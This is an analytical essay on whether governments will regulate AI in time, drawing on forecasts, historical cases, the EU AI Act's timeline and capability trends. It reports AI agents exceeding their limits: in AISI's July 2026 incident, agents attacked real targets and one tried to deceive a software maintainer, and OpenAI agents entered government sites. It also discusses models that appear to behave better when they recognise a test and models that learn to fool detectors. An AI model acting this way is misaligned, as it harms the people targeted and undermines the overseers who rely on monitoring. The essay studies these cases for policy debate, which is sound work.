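# The objection that governments will regulate AI before it becomes dangerous

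## What the reassurance claims and who makes it

Many researchers, and some heads of AI companies, warn that advanced artificial intelligence could do grave and even irreversible harm. People could use it to make weapons, or AI systems could pursue their own goals and escape human control. A common reply is that governments will regulate AI before it becomes seriously dangerous, as they regulated aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. We call this claim the reassurance. It is a prediction about politics, so someone can accept every technical argument about what AI might do and still take comfort in it. The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

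Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, gave a version of this reassurance in June 2025 while discussing "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or causes a comparably permanent disaster. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he reasons that "if p(doom) is actually high, at some point, all of humanity is aligned" on preventing it, which gives the danger a "self-modulating aspect". It is harder to tell how high he thinks the risk is. Critics quote him as calling the underlying risk "pretty high", and the general sense of his remarks supports them, but the transcribed sentence makes little sense and, read literally, means something closer to the opposite.

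Pichai also speaks of humanity in that passage, not of governments. Humanity could rise to the moment through law, but companies could also stop on their own, or scientists could refuse to do the work. The reassurance adds to Pichai's faith the assumption that governments would be the ones to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, found the remark egregious. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AIs under control, and people in the industry who say that regulation will fix the problem. This account comes from two campaigners' own meetings, and Pichai's appeal to all of humanity only partly fits it. Still, they have noticed that the reassurance is less likely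 to come true if the people who would have to act believe it.

### The argument written out

Pichai was speaking off the cuff. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett set the argument down properly in late 2023, and his is the strongest written version. His target was what he called the "assumption of an inattentive humanity": the premise, usually unstated, that society will miss the risks of AI until it is too late, or will notice and do little. He found it all over the stories that worried people told about the future. In one from 2022, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets the news as quickly as an oil spill. (Stefan Schubert's name for this habit of underestimating how hard people will work to avert a disaster they can see coming is sleepwalk bias.)

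Barnett's evidence came from the previous year. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted a summit, Congress had held a hearing, and prominent AI scientists had signed a warning about extinction. AI was still fairly harmless then and had barely affected the economy. Barnett inferred that if governments were already acting, they would go much further once the systems grew powerful. Part of this evidence is now weaker, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

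He gave three reasons for expecting serious regulation by default, without any special push from activists:

- People think ahead, and often (though not always) rely on well-informed experts.
- AI capabilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, so there will be time to study how weaker models fail.
- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing for people to care about.

The argument depends most on gradual growth. In an older kind of scenario, an obscure team in a basement builds a system that improves itself until it dominates the world, all within weeks or hours, and no legislature could respond. Barnett thought this scenario, at least in its literal form, had become very unlikely.

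He also gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Deception is a demanding test for regulators because a model that behaves well only when examined could pass ordinary checks. Measures that would count included rigorous testing in a simulation, questioning a model after tampering with its internal weights (he compared this to getting it drunk), and using a separate model as a lie detector. His range rises to roughly 75–94% if AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives before 2035.

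Barnett did not think such rules would catch every deception, and he said he was not advising complacency. He wanted people who worry about AI to put less effort into getting rules passed at all and more into getting good ones, because legislators who don't understand a technology tend to get the details wrong. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to break digital locks even when the copying infringed no copyright. He also granted that the technical problem might be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, though he saw no strong evidence for that. The best-argued version of the reassurance is therefore much more modest than the slogan, since Barnett expected a lot of regulation but left its quality partly open.

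### What forecasters expected

A few months before Barnett wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why careful people disagree so much about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week exercise in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were "skeptics", including nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The other eleven were "concerned", mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Participants read each other's arguments, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change someone's mind.

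Few people changed their minds. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

Most of the written disagreement centred on four points, one of which was whether society would respond adequately. Skeptics argued that governments are usually effective regulators and that political systems push back once a technology starts doing damage. One skeptic, who compared humanity to an immune system, described a "warning paradox" in which a serious response becomes likelier as more people worry, so his own low forecast depended partly on other people's high ones. This is a more careful version of Pichai's idea that the risk is self-modulating. The concerned side answered that global efforts on nuclear weapons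 and climate change had fallen short, that regulation tends to follow an incident, and that financial and political incentives favour incaution. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary of an interview with Karger, also lists humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate among the main differences between the camps.

It would be natural to conclude that the skeptics expected rules and the concerned did not. The forecasts don't bear that out. In ten-minute estimates of whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, the concerned median was 80% and the skeptical median 10%. On a question that participants considered for about an hour, whether Washington would carry out at least five of twelve listed policy ideas by 2030, the order flipped, with 36% for the concerned and 50% for the skeptics. (The skeptics' quick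 estimate for only four of the same twelve had been 15%, which is hard to square with 50% for five, so the quick numbers deserve little weight.)

The median participant in each camp gave the same probability of catastrophe with or without the testing requirement, so the concerned camp considered a testing law likely but nearly irrelevant to the risk. The package of five policies mattered more to them. Their median estimate of the risk was 18% if it passed and about 28% if it did not. These figures don't isolate the effect of a law, since a forecaster might also take its passage as a sign that AI had become alarming.

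Even some of the concerned participants moved toward the reassurance. Six lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six credited the way policymakers and the public were responding. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and the exercise took place within weeks of GPT-4's release, so its results reflect the argument as it stood in 2023.

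The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, of the institute's standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. The median expert also saw a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, defined as AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. Multiplying those last two medians gives a rough estimate of a 31% chance of a major harm event by 2035. So the panel seems to expect a first restriction sooner than a first disaster on that scale, which gives the reassurance real but limited support.

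The panelists disagreed about what would determine the timing of restrictions. Some expected warning shots (visible incidents, short of catastrophe, that show a larger danger is real) to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Those who expected restrictions to come late thought companies' voluntary restraint would substitute for state action.

Recent statements from company leaders sound more like demands that governments regulate AI than predictions that they will. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said in autumn 2026 that AI is too important not to regulate and that its capabilities should not outrun the management of its risks, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, finds policymakers increasingly open to acting but worries that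 their early steps are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. Others defend a later response, arguing that democratic governments are supposed to react to problems once they take shape because premature rules set a course that is hard to change.

### "Regulate" and "dangerous"

On June 12, 2026, just after the panel's survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was clearly AI regulation in the ordinary sense, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count it because its question was about restricting a model's release, and these models were already out.

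Much of the disagreement over the reassurance is about what "regulate" and "dangerous" mean. "Regulate" can mean making any rule at all or making rules sufficient to prevent the harm in question, with many possibilities in between. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. A binding rule is a legal requirement backed by a penalty or a power to stop the conduct. "Dangerous" can refer to the first real harms or to an irreversible catastrophe.

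If "regulate" is read in the easy sense and "dangerous" in the distant sense, the reassurance is that some government will make some rule about AI before an irreversible catastrophe. The June directive already satisfies this version. The demanding version is that governments will have sufficient rules in force before AI becomes capable of such a catastrophe. The directive does not establish that, and neither would the kind of testing law that the concerned forecasters expected but gave little weight. Even if Barnett's forecast came true in full, the demanding version could still fail, because he predicted sensible precautions without claiming they would be foolproof.

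The ambiguity can also mislead critics. A death or a fraud in which AI played a part is evidence that governments did not prevent the first harms, but someone who offers the reassurance may not have promised that they would. That person may reply that early, limited harms are what prompt legislatures to act. Critics should test the more demanding version, that governments will regulate AI before it causes an irreversible catastrophe, because that version would justify worrying less.

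### Five premises

For that version to hold, five things have to go right:

1. **The danger gives warning.** Tests or warning shots reveal it while there is still something to be done.
2. **Governments heed the warning.** Officials believe it, and want to act on it more than they want whatever acting would cost them.
3. **Rules take effect in time.** Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which scholars call the pacing problem.
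4. **The rules fit the danger and bind.** They address the conduct that could lead to catastrophe, and developers cannot simply decline to follow them.
5. **Authorities enforce the rules, including across borders.** A strict law in one country does little if a developer in another can build the same system.

Barnett's three reasons mainly support the claims that governments will have warning, political will and time. They offer less support for the claim that rules would be suitable and binding, and even less for the claim that rival states would be held to them. The strongest measure listed in the 2023 study was an enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months by 2030. The concerned camp gave it a median probability of 5%, and the skeptical camp 3%. However, a pause is much more drastic than most cross-border enforcement would need to be.

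A person can find each of the five premises likely and still have no good reason to expect all of them to hold. If each premise has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%.

The 80% is invented, though, and the real figures could be higher. A government that believes a warning and passes a strict law in response has already shown much of the will it needs to enforce that law. The chance of catastrophe would also be lower than the 67% chance that the chain breaks, because catastrophe might be avoided in other ways. A company may hold back a model without being ordered to, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Making AI systems pursue what people intend may be easier than engineers feared. A government that ignores one warning may also act on a later one.

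The method is also suspect, because splitting a claim into enough steps will make almost anything look improbable. Both camps in the 2023 study did this. The skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong within a short time, and the concerned replied that survival would require many things to go right. Multiplying probabilities won't settle which camp had the better list, but it does show how much confidence the reassurance requires at each step. Anyone who is 90% sure of the whole chain has to be, on average, about 98% sure of each step.

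## Would the danger be noticed, and would governments care?

Before any legislature acts, somebody has to see the danger coming, and officials have to care enough to act. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), by the philosopher Stefan Schubert, gives a general reason to expect both. It argues that people who predict disasters often underestimate how much others will do to prevent them. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Forecasters predicted environmental collapse and resource shortages, and before 2000 many people feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Schubert thinks most of these could have become catastrophes if people had not acted with determination and ingenuity.

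He saw two causes for the bias. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The second is that people confuse predictions, which are what the speaker would bet on, with warnings, which are what the speaker thinks will happen unless someone acts. A warning taken for a prediction will sound too gloomy, because someone usually does act.

Schubert noted that speakers might have a reason to predict disaster outright instead of saying "there will be a disaster if nobody does anything." The conditional warning doesn't alarm anyone much, because everybody knows that people will take some action. A flat prediction is more alarming, and if it alarms people enough, they prevent the disaster and the prediction turns out to be false.

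His examples are hand-picked, though, and his readers had no trouble finding others. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War, and they failed. One reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of predicted disasters, which would be hard to gather. Schubert replied that he had never said people don't sleepwalk, only that they do it less often than others expect. He also listed conditions that make it likelier:

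- The catastrophe comes too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will come at all, or the people who would have to act can't easily observe it.
- People can see it, but it isn't vivid enough (especially to voters) to displace more immediate concerns, as with climate change.
- Conflicts get in the way, or everyone hopes that others will bear the cost.
- The technical problem is harder than it first looked.

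Schubert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people) as a possible example of the second condition. The fourth seems to describe rival companies and rival states fairly well, and people who worry about AI mostly believe the fifth as well. So someone can agree that sleepwalk bias is real and still expect AI to be one of the exceptions.

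Schubert wrote that if pessimistic predictions can defeat themselves, so can optimistic ones, and this caution matters more for the reassurance than any of his examples. The year-2000 problem passed quietly because programmers spent years fixing old code. A programmer who quit in 1997, confident that programmers would fix it, would have been free-riding on the colleagues who stayed. Similarly, if governments regulate AI because people press for it, the expectation of regulation gives nobody a reason to stop pressing. Barnett may be right that activists needn't make a special effort, but somebody still has to press for regulation, whether scientists, voters or employees who resign.

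### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that any sign would be clear enough to set off the effort Schubert describes. His essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% did. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

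Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and they all see calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argued that AI would give many signs of danger but no clear alarm. People could respond to every impressive result by saying the task had turned out to be easier than they thought, which is roughly what they said about chess after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. Experts couldn't be relied on to know how close a breakthrough was either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three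 years before he ran one.

Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure". He wrote that a country careless enough to protect everyone's bank account with a nine-digit number will not become careful after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to react well to the theft would not have made the mistake in the first place.

Parts of this now look wrong. He expected that, until very near the end, the heads of major AI groups would keep writing articles about how foolish it is to worry about extinction. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Two days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements on the most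 capable models (Lehane, 2026). He added that the company now backed some Californian bills it had not endorsed before, and he gave the recent jump in capabilities as the reason.

That is almost exactly what Yudkowsky had said would not happen. In 2013 he criticised forecasts like "after this event, everyone will see the truth and support my policy". As AI improved, he expected the public to see one more press release, the same small group to stay worried, and politicians to use the news to argue for policies they already liked. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with him at the time. He thought it very likely that AI researchers and the elites who listened to them would see human-level AI coming and try in good faith to deal with it.

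On the question of attention, Christiano has been much closer to the truth. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes an online panic in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for fellow senators. (Christiano himself joined OpenAI's board that week.)

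Other parts of the forecast have held up. Axios reported that alarm in Washington was growing only slowly, and that Americans had already soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. Politicians can address these ordinary political grievances without doing anything about loss of control. There is also still no sign of danger that everyone accepts. One post drew 110 million views, but the president of the United States was calling the fear a hoax that same month.

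The reassurance may not need a fire alarm. Yudkowsky was writing mainly against people who wanted to put off technical safety research until AGI was visibly near. Governments often pass laws that a large minority considers foolish. A law needs a legislative majority and, in the United States, usually a president's signature, which is easier to get than common knowledge. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, government action will be harder and come later, but it will still be possible.

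The smoke experiment helps explain why the engineers and politicians whom Yudkowsky and Soares met each expected the other side to solve the problem. Each group takes the other's calm as reassurance. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even politicians' talk of winning an AI race assumes engineers will solve the problem, since nobody can win a race to superintelligence unless engineers first learn to control what they build. But the politicians may have meant a less dangerous race, such as one to build better chatbots. An adviser told Yudkowsky and Soares in June 2025 that Congress, with important exceptions, didn't seem to believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence.

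The engineers' half has weakened since then. Lehane writes that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone, and promises voluntary standards while Congress deliberates. Asking for a law puts little burden on a company until the law passes, but it makes it harder for a senator to assume that the company has everything under control.

### Three earlier dangers

Three earlier technologies are useful comparisons because governments regulated one after serious harm, one before any harm, and one partway through.

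A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and by the time the company withdrew it in late 1961, it had harmed thousands of babies, many of whom were born with severely shortened limbs. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept refusing the application on the grounds that the safety evidence was poor. The company applying to sell it had still given samples to more than a thousand American doctors. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a drug bill that had stalled. Newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and in October Congress passed a much stronger law, which required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked and get FDA approval before selling it.

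Yudkowsky allowed an exception to the law of continued failure for institutions that already do most things right. The FDA was one, so the better rules that followed this shock don't refute the law. Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), traces much of the 1962 system to practices its officials had developed during the 1950s. The disaster won votes for a system that was already half built. It also had an obvious cause, and pharmacies could stop selling the drug. The injuries were permanent, but the harm stopped growing once people stopped taking the pills.

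Scientists restricted their own work on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms, before anyone was hurt. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments that might create a dangerous microbe. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976, and later loosened them as the feared hazards failed to appear.

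Asilomar is the most encouraging of the three cases for someone who wants to believe in foresight, but it gives less support to a prediction about governments. Scientists started it, the guidelines bound only laboratories that took federal research money, and Congress considered several bills without passing one. The hazard turned out to be small, so nobody learned whether the precautions would have worked against a large one. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg stressed that most of the researchers had worked in public institutions. He warned that such an agreement would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field, and companies already dominate frontier AI.

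The ozone case falls between the other two. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but a strong treaty took longer. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to large cuts in CFCs, and they later strengthened it into a phase-out.

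Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Their willingness to act on disputed evidence is probably the best historical evidence against the fire alarm argument. But they had advantages that AI regulators may not have. Instruments could measure the damage, a few companies made most of the gas responsible, and substitutes were on the way. Most importantly, the ozone layer slowly repairs itself once emissions fall, so the damage could be reversed even though governments acted more than a decade late.

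In all three cases, people could make one or more mistakes and still be around to correct them. Most AI failures are like that too, and Barnett's hope that engineers will learn from weaker models depends on this. Yudkowsky worries about a different kind of failure, in which a system takes control from people and leaves nobody able to write a better law afterwards. Smaller accidents could still teach regulators what to do if they resemble the large one closely enough, but they may not. awestover suggests in *People will try to make ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, that a sufficiently capable system might behave well for as long as people could punish it, and so give no warning. A developer also can't recall a model once outsiders have copied it, whereas a pharmacy can take a drug off its shelves.

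### The warnings of 2026

An incident in July 2026 looked much like a warning shot. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs the agents went outside the exercise and took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and deceive the volunteer whose approval it needed. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

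The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in a number of runs a faulty instruction made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. AISI could not say with confidence whether the agent knew its targets were real. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI said this was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world.

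People who expect governments to regulate AI before it becomes dangerous can fairly count this as a success. A government institute was looking for problems, found one, stopped the tests within about an hour and published an account of it, despite the embarrassment. The first failure was survivable, and the institute tightened its controls afterwards.

However, AISI had no system to monitor the test as it ran, so it caught the agents only after some of the activity had taken place, when general security monitoring flagged odd traffic. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew. If a specialist body whose job is to notice dangerous abilities can fall behind them, a legislature probably will too. Washington had also restricted foreigners' use of Mythos 5 in June, so the clearest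 demonstration of what the model might do came after it was in use.

Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission, and it stopped training its most advanced models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was its second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers the pause, which ran from September 20 to October 1. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, during the pause the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

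OpenAI's eleven-day pause is evidence that warnings can slow development, and it counts against the view that companies will ignore anything short of catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that governments will regulate AI before it becomes dangerous, because OpenAI decided when to stop and when to start again.

Some people expect warnings to have the opposite effect. awestover predicts that most signs of danger will become arguments for speed, because nobody wants a rival to have a frightening capability first. The essay also describes a failure in which developers keep training a model that sets off a "danger detector" until it stops doing so, which may only teach the model to fool the detector. AISI's October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that newer Claude models attacked less often in a replay of the July scenario but said more often that they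 were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. This result is consistent with the worry about fooling detectors but doesn't prove it.

President Trump's statements over the autumn show some of both reactions. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later, AI executives were due to meet him in Washington, and in early October he announced a task force. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*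 (2026).

Within about ten weeks he went from denying the danger to accepting that it needed managing, faster than Yudkowsky's forecast would suggest. He still did not support binding rules, and the condition about China is the one to expect if awestover's argument is right. In his view, officials should not give up much in order to act, which weakens the premise that governments will heed a warning.

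Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went much further in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of November 30, 2026. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

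All this still counts even though some dangerous capability came first, because a warning shot needs a system that can do something alarming. Thalidomide and the ozone hole were also much worse than anything AISI found. The demanding version of the reassurance only requires the warnings to come before AI can cause an irreversible catastrophe, and so far they have. They have also changed what companies do and what leaders say within weeks or months, though laws are slower. Burnham, who thinks the tipping point may be near, has indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated AI bill that a parliamentary committee asked for in September.

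## Could rules arrive in time?

Britain's delay in passing an AI law is not unusual. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pacing problem as structural, so it would persist even if every legislator were capable and concerned. A legislature has to consult people, draft a text, win a majority and give businesses time to comply, while an AI company only has to finish its next model.

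Governments could legislate earlier, but that runs into one side of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can steer it easily, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Barnett's worry about clumsy copyright law is about the first problem, legislating before the effects are known.

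The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. According to the report, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. One of its examples is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get better results by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, and the rule doesn't count that extra computation.

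Most of the specialists in European AI policy surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) expected governments to fall behind. The study was a Policy Delphi, an expert survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements instead of producing a consensus. Of the 203 people invited in April 2024, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second (29 different people in all). In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, and 86% called this undesirable. Nearly half wanted severe safety restrictions on ever larger models within a few years, but only 9% thought such restrictions likely.

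The panel was small and had at most two people from industry in either round. One respondent also rejected the premise, arguing that regulation sets out values to which new technologies must conform, so it needn't change for each invention. This seems partly right, since legislators don't rewrite the law against fraud whenever criminals find a new way to commit it. But somebody has to apply the law to the new case, and the panel seems to have recognized this. Asked what would keep the EU's AI law up to date, 84% rated money and staff for enforcement as important, compared with 61% for a definition of AI that isn't tied to particular technologies.

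### Europe started early

That law, the AI Act, is a useful test because the European Union (EU) didn't wait for a disaster before acting. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI mainly by its intended use, and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT came out, lawmakers had to deal with models that people could use for almost anything. As one of the Delphi respondents recalled, the original scheme couldn't handle such models well, so the final text covers them separately.

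| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on a few practices begin | 45 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine those developers | 63 |
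| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk uses | 79 |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 87 |

The EU originally set the last two dates for August 2026 and August 2027 but postponed them in 2026, so drafting and negotiation explain only part of the length of the process. Ojanen and colleagues describe the Commission's wider push to loosen its digital rules as a response to growing geopolitical competition, so the problem there is a lack of political will more than slow lawmaking.

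People who expect regulation to arrive in time can take some comfort from this history. Lawmakers rewrote a bill halfway through to cover a technology that had barely existed when the Commission proposed the bill, and duties for new general-purpose models were in force 32 months after ChatGPT came out. No catastrophe happened in the meantime. But Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos four months before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching those duties, even though this government had started early, with a large staff and a bill already proposed.

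### What a delay costs

People who worry about AI care so much about these months because capability could grow a lot during them. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a delay of *L* months. Over 18 months, the period built into the proposed SAFE AI Act in the United States, it would grow by a factor of about 6 if it doubles every seven months, or about 23 if it doubles every four.

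The seven-month figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR hires skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a task takes people when METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing it. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can run on its own. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR (2026) reports that in its original data the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

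As a rough check, Bengio and colleagues write that agents can reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Tripling in a year means doubling about every seven and a half months.

On the seven-month doubling trend, the time horizon grew about 48-fold between the Commission's proposal and the AI Act's entry into force. By the time the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, it had grown more than 150-fold.

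The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. (With an error of 10%, horizons would grow by a factor of between 5 and 7 during an 18-month delay, instead of 6.) But a systematic error in the human times could shift any model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measurements are weaker at the top of the scale, where the current models are, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Mythos, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment,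 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

A 48-fold increase in time horizon while the EU wrote a law doesn't mean that AI became 48 times more dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software tasks that a computer can mark, and agents do worse on messier work. Multiplying the length of a task by the same amount also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

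Danger also depends on what a model tries to do, who can use it, and how good everyone else's defences are. It probably rises in jumps. A model that can do nine-tenths of the work of making a weapon might be little use to a novice who can't do the rest, but a slightly better model might be enough. So a three-year delay could be harmless, while a three-month delay could be disastrous if a model gains such an ability during it. The formula shows how far the technology can advance while a bill is pending, but somebody still has to work out whether that advance makes it dangerous.

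A law that requires tests of every new frontier model will apply to next year's models as well as this year's, but one that lists particular tests or fixes a number in the text will become outdated much sooner.

### Is the pace itself rising?

A seven-month doubling time may already be out of date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible curves with the history of four capability measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

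More dramatic figures came out in November. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code, because he wants companies to use this measure in shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record. The logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

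Nobody knows how to convert a fall in loss into a gain in capability, let alone an increase in danger, so it would be a mistake to put that number into the formula. A sevenfold speed-up would cut the doubling time from seven months to about one, and an 18-month delay would then multiply capability by roughly 260,000. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indexes of capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output to work on a problem.

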